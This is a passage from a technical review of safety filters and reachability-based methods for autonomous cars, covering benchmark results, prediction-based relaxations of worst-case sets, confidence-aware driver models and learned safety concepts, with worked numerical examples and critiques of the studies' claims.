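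More recent studies measure the effect of adding a safety filter to a neural network that plans the car's path, using closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. A common problem is that filtered cars often stop and never start moving again. Most of the filters are simpler than a worst-case value function, so the results do not show how much full protection against a hostile driver would reduce performance.

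*AutoAgent0* (2026) makes the broadest comparison, adding several safety systems to the same learned planner, SparseDriveV2. The test used 160 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, half ordinary and half with unusual situations. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations, and the success rate is the share of routes the car completes properly.

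| Safety system | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| RSS, braking only | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| MPC that adjusts speed | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| MPC that adjusts speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Slowing down when the planner is uncertain | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

The three systems that change only the car's speed raised the driving score slightly but reduced the success rate by 8 to 18 percentage points. The MPC that also steers lowered both. In one example, the MPC stopped for an obstacle and stayed there until time ran out. The driving score partly hides this failure because a car that stops early also avoids penalties. Each car drove each route only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

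AutoAgent0 checks each planned trajectory against fixed rules. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or driving around the obstacle. AutoAgent0 then checks this manoeuvre against the same rules. In experiments, the rule check alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but also lowered the success rate from 63.4% to 60.0%.

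Better perception then raised success to 74.0% and reduced collisions to 0.050 per route, partly because the filter no longer reacted to objects that weren't there. Poor perception had therefore caused some of the performance loss that seemed to come from caution. Adding the recovery manoeuvres increased success to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145 per route, since driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. The full system also gave a rougher ride, and in a separate benchmark SparseDriveV2's comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0 when AutoAgent0 supervised it.

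However, a safety check doesn't always slow the car down. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a system that rejects plans in which the rectangles around two vehicles would overlap. On 36 simulated routes, removing this check changed the distance driven by less than 0.2% but increased collisions from 10 to 17. Removing the planner's reward for progress, rather than the check, cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the car moved forward much less. Researchers therefore need to report the distance driven alongside the number of collisions.

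### Keeping more than one plan

A filter may also stall because it tries to follow a plan that has become impossible. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) tested this with a simulated car that could park in any of four places, where the learned policy gave each a probability. They compared a filter that stayed as close as possible to the most likely plan with their proposed filter, which considered all four plans together.

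Neither filter had a collision in 100 scenarios. When a wall blocked the most likely parking places and both filters used a two-second horizon, the single-plan filter stopped near the wall and never parked, while the other parked in all 50 scenarios. In the open layout, the single-plan filter parked in all 50 scenarios with a two-second horizon and in none with a one-second horizon. Evidently, a short horizon can make a filter as unhelpful as too much caution can.

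The minimally interventional controller on X1 has the same limitation, because it tracks one trajectory until the planner supplies another. Leung and colleagues suggest that the planner's prediction model could help the controller choose a better backup than the command that minimises tracking error.

Jun and Joa also derive a limit on how much a filter can reduce the policy's return, the total reward it expects to collect:

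J_filtered ≥ J_original − √2 · d · A · √δ / (1 − d)².

In this formula, d is the discount applied to each future step, A is the largest difference that one action can make to the expected return, and δ limits how far the filtered policy's probabilities differ from the original ones. The limit on the loss is very loose. With illustrative values of d = 0.99, A = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1,400, but the original policy's return in the tests was 528.

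The formula also gives no useful limit, because δ, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, is infinite here. The filter outputs one definite command, while the original policy spreads its probability over a continuous range. Jun and Joa measured the original policy's return, 528, with no obstacles. With a two-second horizon and the wall in place, the proposed filter's return was 366, about 31% lower, but the difference includes detours that any driver would have had to make.

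### Building the check into the planner

Recent results support the finding that planners do better when they know about the safety constraints, but this helps only if the planner can act on them in time. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer sends the planner the obstacles it has confirmed. The car completed 29 of 39 runs in the nuPlan driving simulator, where the planner sometimes started to change lanes before the safety layer had to brake. In the CARLA simulator, where the planner replanned too late or not at all, every run ended early.

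*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) corrects a diffusion planner's trajectory at every step of its refinement. The filter changes the car's speed but not its steering, so the car stays on the path the network planned. In nuPlan scenarios, the overall score, which includes collisions, progress and comfort, rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on the standard set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a harder one.

Most of the gain on the standard set seems to come from avoided crashes. The original planner crashed in about 7% of the scenarios and scored zero in them. With the filter, it crashed in only about 10% of those same scenarios, and their average score rose to 0.59. This accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.05 overall improvement, so the filter apparently reduced performance little in the other scenarios.

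When the filter also reacted to cars that posed no threat, such as those in the oncoming lane, the score in the difficult group fell from 0.59 to 0.47 and collisions rose slightly. The score was also 0.47 when the filter corrected only the finished plan instead of every step. But correcting every step made planning five times slower, at two plans a second. The filter also relies on predictions of where other cars will go, so it could fail if a driver does something else.

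The benefit of a filter also depends on the planner. In *BridgeGuard*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate how far a planned position is inside an obstacle, and used it to nudge two diffusion planners towards safer paths. On 220 CARLA routes, the weaker planner's success rate rose from 58.2% to 74.1%. The stronger planner's rose from 75.0% to 76.4%, or only three more routes. Its average over repeated runs was 75.2%, so that gain may be chance, although its driving score improved by about three points. The safety proof applies to an idealised version of the process, not to the network Qiu and colleagues tested.

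*AutoAgent0* shows the same pattern across a wider range of planners. Its supervision raised the success rate from 32.0% to 69.0% for UniAD, an older planner, but only from 85.0% to 90.3% for BridgeDrive, a much stronger one.

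## Using predictions to relax the worst case while driving

A planner that takes V into account still has to stay out of a set that allows for every manoeuvre the human car can physically make. Most drivers never attempt most of those manoeuvres. A driver halfway through a left turn, for example, is unlikely to swerve right, and a set that leaves out the swerve gives the robot car more room. Recomputing the set whenever a prediction changes would take hours, even with five states. Engineers can instead compute several smaller sets in advance, each for a different kind of driving, and use the prediction to choose which one the controller uses.

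### Six driving modes

Li and colleagues built such a system for two cars meeting at a T-intersection or a roundabout. They ran a learned predictor on recorded traffic and converted its predicted paths into about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turning rate. A clustering algorithm then sorted the pairs into six modes by comparing each with six typical actions the researchers had chosen by hand.

| Mode | Typical acceleration (m/s²) | Typical turning rate (rad/s) |
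|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | −1.5 | 0 |
| Stable | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 1.5 | 0 |
| Left turn | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right turn | 0 | −0.25 |
| Roundabout | 0 | 0.4 |

For each mode, they drew a rectangle around its outermost data points and used the edges as limits on the human car's actions. They solved the HJI equation once for each mode and once more with the human car's full physical limits. The controller falls back on this last solution when the predicted action lies outside all six rectangles.

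On the road, a switching controller looks up V for the current mode and a separate V for the robot car and the kerbs. It follows the plan while both values are above zero. Otherwise it applies the avoidance command for the lower one.

The rectangles overlap, so an action can belong to more than one mode. The paper's formula then makes a mode's probability proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance from the action to the nearest edge of that mode's rectangle. This seems backwards. An action 0.1 units inside the left-turn rectangle and 0.4 units inside the roundabout rectangle gets an 80% probability of being a left turn, although it lies much deeper inside the roundabout one.

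### Results with perfect predictions

Li and colleagues simulated three pairs of paths at each location, with 10 or 20 starting positions for each pair. The robot car's task was to follow its path at 2 m/s. The table shows how many metres it strayed from that path with the mode-based sets and with the full worst-case set.

| Case | Average, modes | Average, worst case | Maximum, modes | Maximum, worst case |
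|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection 1 | 3.39 | 2.01 | 16.70 | 4.02 |
| Intersection 2 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 3.32 | 5.81 |
| Intersection 3 | 1.45 | 1.82 | 2.98 | 3.53 |
| Roundabout 1 | 2.32 | 2.81 | 3.96 | 4.60 |
| Roundabout 2 | 2.95 | 4.70 | 7.17 | 16.62 |
| Roundabout 3 | 1.90 | 2.36 | 4.33 | 5.05 |

The mode-based sets did better in five of the six cases. The largest gain was in the second roundabout case, where the average deviation fell by 37%. Safety was about the same with the mode-based and worst-case sets. The paper counts 32 approaches to within half a metre with no safety controller, two with the mode-based sets and one with the worst-case set, but it is inconsistent about whether these are trials or time steps.

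In the first intersection case, the robot car avoided the oncoming car by moving towards a kerb. The kerb controller then took over and pushed the car further along until it could not return to its path. The failure came from handling the two dangers separately, not from the prediction. As in the Stanford simulations with a wall, escaping one danger led the car into the other.

The simulated human car drove exactly along its predicted path in every case, so the prediction could not have been wrong. Li and colleagues state that they assumed the prediction to be 100% correct. Their results therefore show how much a smaller set can help at best, but not what happens when the driver departs from the prediction.

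### What the probabilistic guarantee is worth

For imperfect predictions, Li and colleagues claim that the controller guarantees safety with probability

p_safety = p_predict × p_mode,

where p_predict is the probability of the predicted trajectory and p_mode is the probability that this trajectory belongs to the chosen mode. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. That leaves a 28% chance that the driver does something the chosen set may not cover. The chance of a crash is much lower, since most of what drivers do is harmless, but the worst-case set was meant to remove this dependence on what drivers usually do.

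The 0.72 is also hard to interpret. The mode probability is a ratio of distances, and the paper does not compare it with how often drivers were in each mode. The trajectory probability is the predictor's own estimate, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong, as it was in the Zoox crash. The product of the two can also be too low, because a driver who leaves the predicted trajectory may still stay within the limits of the mode.

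The formula covers a single prediction, but Li and colleagues computed their sets for an unlimited horizon. The guarantee therefore requires the driver to stay within the mode's limits for the whole encounter. If an encounter needed five predictions, each with an independent 72% chance of being right, all five would be right only 19% of the time. Successive predictions are not independent, so the real figure would probably be higher, but the formula does not show how to calculate it.

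The fallback doesn't help much with this uncertainty, because the controller uses it when an action matches no mode, but not when the classifier is uncertain between two modes.

### When the driver changes mode

A state that is safe under one mode may already be unsafe when the driver switches to another. In the car-following example, the robot car travels at 12 m/s behind a human car at 8 m/s, and both can brake at 6 m/s². Suppose that in the steady-driving mode the human brakes at no more than 1 m/s². The robot car can then match the human car's speed in 0.8 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by at most 4²/(2 × 5) = 1.6 metres. Any gap above 1.6 metres is safe in this mode, but the gap must be above 6.67 metres in the worst case, when the human brakes at 6 m/s².

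At a gap of 4 metres, V is 2.4 metres in the table for steady driving and −2.67 metres in the worst-case table. If the human brakes fully, even a perfect classifier can only switch the controller to a table in which the crash is already unavoidable. Both cars brake at 6 m/s², so the gap keeps closing at 4 m/s and they collide one second later.

An earlier warning would have prevented this. While the human car holds its speed, full braking by the robot car raises the worst-case V at 8 m/s, so the robot car needs to start braking a third of a second before the human car does. A classifier that recognises braking only after it has begun cannot give that warning.

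To be more careful, the controller could use the lowest V among all plausible modes. This still isn't enough, because each table assumes that the driver never changes modes. A driver who switches between modes may be able to force a crash that a driver who stays in one mode could not.

### Measuring trust in the predictor

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), Tian, Sun and colleagues object that the method of Li and colleagues "blindly trusts" its forecasts. Their own method keeps checking the predictor against what the driver does and widens the range of assumed actions when the two disagree.

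The idea comes from Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, who applied it to a small quadcopter flying around a walking person. Their model gives each action u in state x the probability

P(u | x; β) = e^{βQ(x, u)} / Σ e^{βQ(x, u′)}, summed over all actions u′,

where Q measures how well an action serves the goal that the model attributes to the person. Psychologists interpret β as how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as how well the model describes the person. If β is high, the model expects the person to take the best action. If β is zero, every action is equally likely.

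The program keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every observed action with Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(u | x; β) · b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) · b(β′), summed over all values β′.

Between observations, it moves the probabilities slightly towards equality, so that older evidence gradually loses its influence.

A probabilistic reachable set is a forward reachable set that leaves out places the person is unlikely to reach. Li and colleagues mention an earlier version for cars, the empirical reachable set, which rejects unlikely trajectories. Fisac and colleagues instead give each place a probability, and the set spreads out when the person behaves unexpectedly.

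The experiments used recordings of 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter flying around them. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the model. The quadcopter with a varying β nearly always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than quadcopters with a fixed high or low β.

The planner accepts a plan if its estimated chance of collision is at most 1%, but the estimate is optimistic because it uses the highest chance at any single moment instead of the chance over the whole plan. Suppose a plan has a 0.9% chance of collision at each of 20 moments, and each chance comes from a different path that the person might take. The chance of collision over the whole plan is 18%, but the planner's estimate is 0.9%, so the planner accepts the plan. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge the optimism and argue that constant replanning makes up for it.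 *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work with faster computation.

### How quickly trust falls

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, adapted the method to cars and to neural predictors. Their predictor, Trajectron++, predicts the human-driven car's next actions as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. They replace Σ with Σ/β, where β ranges from β_low to 1. They set β_low to 0.03, so the standard deviation can grow to 5.8 times its original size.

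The program tracks only two hypotheses, full trust (β = 1) and minimum trust (β = β_low), and updates them with

b_new(β) ∝ f(u; μ, Σ/β) · b(β),

where f is the height of the bell curve at the observed action. It then uses the average of the two values of β, weighted by their probabilities.

This rule determines the speed of the reaction. For a single kind of action, such as braking, an observation z standard deviations from the prediction multiplies the odds of minimum trust by √β_low · e^{z²(1 − β_low)/2}. With β_low = 0.03, this factor takes the following values.

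| Distance from the prediction | Odds of minimum trust multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 410 |

Suppose the program starts with a 95% probability of full trust. One observation three standard deviations from the prediction lowers this to 58%, and a second lowers it to 9%. A single observation four standard deviations away lowers it to below 5%. Nakamura and Bansal used recordings that give positions every half second, so losing trust takes half a second to a second. The formula also explains their finding that trust returns more slowly with a higher β_low, since each accurate prediction then shifts the odds by less.

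The human car's forward reachable set changes with the level of trust in the predictions. Nakamura and Bansal trained a DeepReach network that takes the limits on the driver's actions as extra inputs, 14 in total, and checks for a collision in about 4 milliseconds.

The researchers tested the system on two recorded scenes that they expected the predictor to handle badly. In one, a car made a U-turn from the far right lane while the robot car approached at 21 m/s. With the trust measure, the robot car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked to a stop at a comfortable 4.2 m/s². Without it, the robot car detected the danger two seconds later, at 10 metres, and hit the other car despite braking at 10 m/s². In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and the robot car detected the danger at 48 metres with the trust measure and at 6 metres without it.

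These are only two examples, and Nakamura and Bansal tuned β_low by hand so that both would end safely. The trust measure also had time to respond, because the human-driven car's odd movements began well before it was in the way. There would be no such early warning if a driver four metres ahead braked hard.

Even at minimum trust, the assumed range of actions is far from the worst case. The program keeps only the central 7.5% of the bell curve, or 0.09 standard deviations on either side of the mean. At minimum trust, this grows to 0.54 times the original standard deviation. An action that causes the loss of trust is three standard deviations from the mean, still well outside the range. Nakamura and Bansal chose the 7.5% to make their forward sets similar in size to those in the original Trajectron++ paper. Because the range is so narrow, their method guarantees nothing when the prediction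 fails.

Tian and colleagues use backward sets that can grow to the full worst-case set. Their model also estimates whether the human driver is leading (expecting the robot car to make room) or following (making room for it). It discards the driver trajectories it predicts are very unlikely, uses the strongest actions in the remaining ones as limits on the driver's actions, and looks up the set stored for those limits.

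Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters with each of several kinds of driver. When a driver behaved as modelled at a roundabout, the rate at which the safety controller took over fell from 23.3 with the full set to 4.7 with the reduced one. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot car, the rates were almost equal, at 42.1 and 41.7, because the reduced set had grown back to nearly its full size. There were no collisions in either case. When they removed the trust measure and kept the rest of the model, the collision rate with the distracted driver was 25%.

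This is good evidence that a set based on predictions needs a trust measure, but the distracted driver was a fairly easy test. Such a driver fits the model badly from the start, so trust is low before the cars get close. A driver who gives way for three seconds and then accelerates would be harder to handle, because trust would be highest just before the change. By the time the set grew, the robot car might already be inside it, and the method has no proof that rules this out.

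### Accounting for what the robot car will learn

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the robot car's changing beliefs in the game. The game's state z combines the physical state x with a belief b, which assigns a probability to each type of person the car might be dealing with. Each type has its own range of possible actions. As the other person acts, x and b both change, and the calculation tracks them together.

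The calculation assumes that, at each moment, the other person may take any action that fits at least one type whose probability is ε or more, but no other action. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. It excludes actions to which the robot car assigned almost no probability a moment earlier. The calculation also allows a type that drops below ε to return later if the evidence for it grows.

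The game is a reach-avoid game, in which the robot car has to get to a target as well as avoid a collision:

V(z) = min{ g(z), max{ ℓ(z), max_{u_R} min_{u_H} V(z′) } }.

Here g is negative in a collision, ℓ is zero or more at the target, and z′ is the next state and belief. The human's action u_H must satisfy the inference hypothesis, and the full version also includes the worst possible disturbances and measurement errors. Hu and colleagues prove that if V is zero or more and the hypothesis holds throughout, the robot car can reach its target without a collision.

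This deals with the problem of changing modes. In the car-following example, a driver whom the robot car believes to be gentle can't brake fully until the probability of the harder-braking type has risen to ε. The calculation determines how quickly that could happen. If a light tap on the brakes would raise the probability that far, and full braking could follow a tenth of a second later, a gap of 4 metres is too short and V is already negative before the tap. If the driver's earlier actions would always give a third of a second's warning, the same gap is safe.

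The other person may also try to deceive the robot car by hiding their type, which gives the paper its name. In one simulation, a car approached someone who was either walking or riding a Segway and who switched between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a rider. The car steered left, which forced the person to move in a way that showed they were walking, and then passed safely on the right.

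Hu and colleagues solved a five-state version on a grid and used reinforcement learning for an 18-state version. The table shows how often the car failed, by hitting the person or leaving the road, in 1,000 trials of each kind.

| Version and behaviour of the person | Plans for the likeliest type only | Worst case over all types | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, hypothesis holds | 11% | 0% | 0% |
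| Grid, hypothesis broken | 16.4% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Learned, adversary, hypothesis holds | 40.7% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Learned, adversary, hypothesis broken | 62.5% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Learned, person walking to a goal | 10.3% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

When the hypothesis held, the grid version was as safe as the worst-case controller and finished in 4.7 seconds instead of 6.3. When the hypothesis did not hold, the proof no longer applied and the car failed in 3.3% of trials. The learned version has no guarantee even when the hypothesis holds, and the car failed in more than a third of trials against an adversary who violated the hypothesis. The learned worst-case controller was safer in that test, but it failed or ran out of time in 84% of trials.

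A designer can lower ε to guard against less likely types. When ε is zero, the controller always guards against every listed type, but the guarantee can still fail if a person fits none of them.

These tests involved people on foot or on a Segway. Hu and colleagues simulated two cars at one intersection from Waymo's data, using the predictor MTR to supply up to 64 possible futures at each step. The simulated opponent learned to make small movements that shifted MTR's predictions, then to intercept the robot car within the range the new predictions allowed. The robot car with the learned policy slowed early and got through, whereas one that only replanned with each new prediction crashed. One intersection is too small a sample to show how often the policy would fail in traffic.

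### Accounting for the robot car's influence

In traffic weaving, the human driver's next move depends partly on what the robot car does. SLIDE, the method introduced in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024), uses this dependence in its safety calculation. Its predictor takes the robot's plan as an input, as the Stanford planner's does, and the robot guards only against responses predicted to be likely given that plan.

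SLIDE was tested on two simulated robot arms, one playing the human, reaching for objects on the same table. Taking the robot's plan into account reduced the range of actions the robot had to guard against from about 62% of the physical range to about 40%. In 1,000 trials, SLIDE took 1.9 seconds on average to reach an object and collided in 1.9% of trials. A worst-case controller took 2.6 seconds and collided in 1.4%.

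Pandya and colleagues then changed the human's behaviour without retraining the robot. The collision rate was 1.8% with a human who never changed target and 3.8% with one who always went for whichever target the robot seemed to be pursuing. The method does not guarantee safety in either case, because it uses reinforcement learning to approximate the game. They suggest switching to the worst-case controller when the predictions get worse, but did not test this.

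The simulated human did change target in response to the robot, because it was programmed to. Cause and effect are less clear in recorded traffic, so a predictor trained on it can mistake correlation for causation. In SLIDE, that mistake would shrink the range of human behavior that the safety calculation guards against, and there is no separate safety controller to catch it.

### Learning a driver's limits from what they have done

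A robot car can also learn a driver's limits without a trained predictor. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a planner that draws an ellipse around the accelerations it has seen from a particular driver. The planner assumes future accelerations will lie inside the ellipse and uses it to compute the human-driven car's forward reachable set. If it later sees an acceleration outside the ellipse, it enlarges the ellipse.

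The planner computes two trajectories at once. The nominal trajectory assumes that the human car will hold its velocity, while the contingency trajectory must avoid the whole forward set. Both begin with the same five steps, or 0.4 seconds, so the robot car can always start on the nominal trajectory and then switch to the contingency one. The paper proves that a safe contingency trajectory will continue to exist, but only if the driver stays inside the ellipse for longer than the four-second planning horizon and the robot car can remain safe at the end of the plan.

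The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the first time a driver does something unexpected. The tests started with a deliberately small ellipse that allowed only 0.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Ignoring measurement errors, a driver within that limit could move 20 centimetres sideways in two seconds, while one who swerved at 2 m/s² would move 4 metres.

Even so, the planner had no collisions in simulations of the highway cut-in mentioned earlier, which the researchers ran three times from each of 11 starting distances. The table compares the planner with three alternatives.

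| Planner | Collisions | Closest distance | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trajectories, both assuming constant velocity | 27.3% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Two trajectories, fixed limits of 3 m/s² | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| One trajectory, learned limits | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Two trajectories, learned limits | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

The single-trajectory planner that used learned limits was the slowest of the four, so learned limits alone did not make the car faster. That planner used a different solver, so the comparison isn't exact, but the second trajectory seems to matter at least as much as the smaller set.

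The cut-in also gave the planner some warning, because the other driver moved over one lane and paused before swerving again as the robot car arrived. The first lane change had probably enlarged the ellipse already, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a driver's first sideways movement were the dangerous one. A designer could cover that case by starting with an ellipse that contains everything the other car can physically do. But the ellipse never shrinks, so the planner would keep the full worst-case set for the whole drive.

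## Deciding what behaviour may reasonably be assumed of other drivers

All the methods that adjust the limits during a drive leave out some actions that the other driver could physically take, so someone has to decide which ones to leave out and on what evidence. Considering every possible action is hardly practical, because the worst-case set can then include cars that are simply driving alongside in the next lane. In the 2024 lectures, Leung says that different stakeholders make different assumptions about what is reasonable.

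In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) propose learning the limits on other drivers' assumed behaviour from recordings of people who drove safely. Leung and other colleagues had set these limits by hand in the 2021 framework, which treats each safety concept as a game.

### Learning from drivers who did not crash

The premise is that careful drivers avoid situations where they couldn't prevent a collision. A driver approaching a parked car, for instance, slows down or moves over while there is still room. If the premise holds, there is a set of states that careful drivers never leave, and from every state in it, some action keeps the car inside the set. Control theorists call this a control invariant set.

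The method only needs recordings of safe driving, which helps because crashes are rare and dangerous to stage. But a recording without a crash can still show unsafe driving, such as a driver who follows too closely and never has to brake hard. The method tolerates a few such outliers, but if most of the recorded drivers tailgate, it will learn to classify tailgating as careful driving.

The program searches for a rule that assigns each state a set of permitted actions, which should include any action the recorded driver took in that state. Because a rule that permits every action would meet this requirement, the program also minimizes the size of the sets.

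The rule takes the form of a control barrier function, which limits how fast a number b may fall. Here b is positive when the cars are apart and zero when they touch. Steering and braking don't change the distance between two cars immediately, however. They change the cars' velocities, which then change the distance. Leung, Veer and colleagues therefore use a high-order barrier function, which applies the same kind of limit twice. In its simplest form, the constraint is

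b″ + (p₁ + p₂) · b′ + p₁p₂ · b ≥ 0,

where b′ is the rate at which b changes, b″ is the rate at which b′ changes, and p₁ and p₂ are the positive constants that the program learns. Only b″ depends on what the drivers do at that moment. Low constants describe a driver who starts to slow down early, and high ones describe a driver who leaves it late.

In the car-following example, b can be the gap. The robot car is travelling at 12 m/s behind a human car at 8 m/s, so b′ is −4. If both constants are 1 per second (an invented value), the constraint becomes

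(human car's acceleration − robot car's acceleration) − 8 + gap ≥ 0.

At a gap of 10 metres, the robot car's acceleration may exceed the human car's by up to 2 m/s². At 8 metres the robot car must brake at least as hard as the human car, and at 5 metres it must brake at least 3 m/s² harder.

### How tightly the limits fit

The program finds the constants by adding up penalties over all the recorded examples and adjusting the constants to lower the total. The penalty is large for an action that breaks the constraint or a state outside the learned set. An action that satisfies the constraint with a margin gets a small penalty, which tightens the limits around the data. This small penalty levels off as the margin grows, so cars that are far apart have little influence on the constants.

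Leung, Veer and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. They generated its paths with a known barrier function, then fitted four types of function to those paths. All but the purely cubic type came close to reproducing the original behaviour. In that test, they weighted breaking the constraint 1,000 times as heavily as satisfying it too easily.

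The choice of weights matters because safe examples alone do not reveal where unsafe behaviour begins. Very loose limits would fit every recording, and only the small penalties and similar terms prevent the program from selecting them. For highway driving, the researchers tried several combinations of weights and kept the one that gave the best results. The limits therefore depend partly on the designer's choices, although the data were supposed to determine them.

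The highway data came from the traffic-weaving trials that Schmerling and colleagues recorded. The learned limits therefore reflect the habits of at most 38 people, who drove in a simulator with no risk of injury.

A real car cannot measure how hard another driver is pressing the pedals, so Leung, Veer and colleagues treated the other car's actions as unknown during training as well. They trained a small autoencoder to predict these actions and, for each example, assumed the most harmful action within three standard deviations of the prediction.

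### Which car has to comply

The constraint applies to the two cars' combined actions, so the safety calculation has to specify which car is responsible for meeting it. In the usual worst-case game, the human chooses second. Whoever chooses second has to satisfy a shared constraint, so the robot car could act recklessly and leave the human to compensate.

In an example with invented numbers, the human car is behind the robot car, and each can brake at up to 6 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The constraint requires the robot car's acceleration to exceed the human car's by at least 3 m/s². V's rate of change, in m/s, is the robot car's acceleration minus twice the human car's. If the robot car chooses first, its best choice is to brake at 3 m/s², because the human must then brake at 6 m/s². V rises at 9 m/s, entirely because the human brakes. If the human chooses first, the human can hold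 a steady speed. The robot car must then accelerate at 3 m/s², and V rises at 3 m/s.

Leung, Veer and colleagues therefore make the human choose first, and they prove that this order is never the more optimistic of the two. The proof requires both the constraint and the rate of change of V to be linear in the cars' actions, as they are in this model. The term H in the HJI equation becomes

H = min_{u_H} max_{u_R} ∇V · f(s, u_R, u_H).

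The human driver may take any action that leaves the robot car with at least one command satisfying the constraint, and the robot car must then choose such a command.

In the car-following example with a gap of 5 metres, the robot car must brake 3 m/s² harder than the human car, but it cannot brake at more than 6 m/s². The calculation therefore assumes that the human brakes at no more than 3 m/s², and the gap, which is unsafe in the worst-case game, becomes safe. The assumed limit on the human's braking is 5 m/s² at 7 metres, and from 8 metres upwards the human may brake fully.

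In this example, the assumption about the human is most generous when the cars are closest, which is when sudden braking would do the most harm. That seems reasonable for a driver approaching from behind, who can see the gap closing. Leung, Veer and colleagues give this case, arguing that the robot car shouldn't have to expect a car behind it to accelerate aggressively. The assumption is harder to defend for a driver in front, who brakes for whatever is on the road ahead and may not know how close the car behind is.

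### How much room the learned limits free

To measure the effect, Leung, Veer and colleagues computed the unsafe set with a two-second horizon and compared it with the ordinary worst-case set, a set that assumes both cars brake fully without steering, and a set that assumes both keep their current velocity. The table gives the share of grid points that each concept marks as unsafe and the difference from the worst case in percentage points.

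| Safety concept | Unsafe | Freed from the worst-case set | Added to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10.92% | – | – |
| Learned limits | 9.77% | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| Both cars brake | 11.92% | 1.52 | 2.52 |
| Both cars keep their velocity | 12.22% | 1.49 | 2.79 |

The learned limits remove about 12% of the worst-case set. They also add a little to it, presumably because the robot car has to obey the constraint too, which sometimes rules out its best evasive manoeuvre. The last two concepts add much more because they don't let the robot car steer to avoid a collision.

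These percentages don't measure how much more freely a car could move in traffic. The grid covers speeds from 15 to 30 m/s and headings up to 72 degrees to either side, and a car nearly sideways at 30 m/s counts as much as one driving straight. A single slice of the set is more informative. When both cars point straight ahead, with the robot car at 18 m/s and the human car at 25 m/s, the worst-case set covers cars in the adjacent lanes. The learned set is much narrower, as it should be if drivers mostly stay in their lanes.

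The researchers also computed V for recorded traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. The recordings contain no collisions, so they expected a good safety concept to rate every state as safe.

| Safety concept | Lowest V | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −0.38 | 0.24 | 4.04 | 9.36 |
| Learned limits | −0.37 | 0.23 | 4.17 | 9.54 |
| Both cars brake | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.52 | 10.94 |
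| Both cars keep their velocity | −0.01 | 0.55 | 4.21 | 9.52 |

The learned limits made almost no difference at the low end, where a safety controller would step in. They raised the median slightly, but a controller would not need to act there. These results make it doubtful that a car using the learned limits would intervene much less often on this highway than one using the worst-case set.

The worst-case set also looks less impractical on the highway than at the roundabout that Tian and colleagues studied, because at least 95% of the highway states were outside it. The two findings are compatible, since a car that spends only 1% of its time inside the set may still enter it in every encounter.

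Leung, Veer and colleagues consider the braking concept too optimistic because it gave the highest values throughout. That may be right, but recordings without a crash can't confirm it, because only near misses and collisions could show whether a concept had rated a dangerous state as safe. The braking concept also marks more of the grid as unsafe than the worst case does, yet it rated every recorded state as safe. The number of grid points a concept marks as unsafe is therefore a poor guide to how it rates states in ordinary traffic.

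### Limits for cyclists

*Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (Noronha and Oh, 2026) also uses a learned model of other road users, in this case cyclists. In work completed in 2020, Noronha and Oh trained an autoencoder on safe encounters to model how a cyclist responds to a car. They then used this model in place of the cyclist's full range of actions in the reachability calculation. The resulting V was part of the reward for a reinforcement-learning program, so it influenced the car's choices without constraining them.

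In tests on 60 recorded encounters, 31.6% of the states along the program's paths were in the unsafe set, compared with 39.0% for the human drivers in the recordings. The program also took less time in total, 233 seconds against 253. Neither the program nor the human drivers came within a metre of a cyclist, which suggests that the unsafe set is still very cautious.

The modified set is larger in one region than the set Noronha and Oh used for comparison. It includes states in which the car is about 2 metres from the cyclist but moving much more slowly, which they explain by saying that a cyclist would feel threatened by a car that close. Restricting what the cyclist may do can only shrink a worst-case set, so their model must do more than restrict the cyclist. V then partly measures the cyclist's comfort, and a negative value no longer means that a collision is possible.

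### Drivers who break the limits

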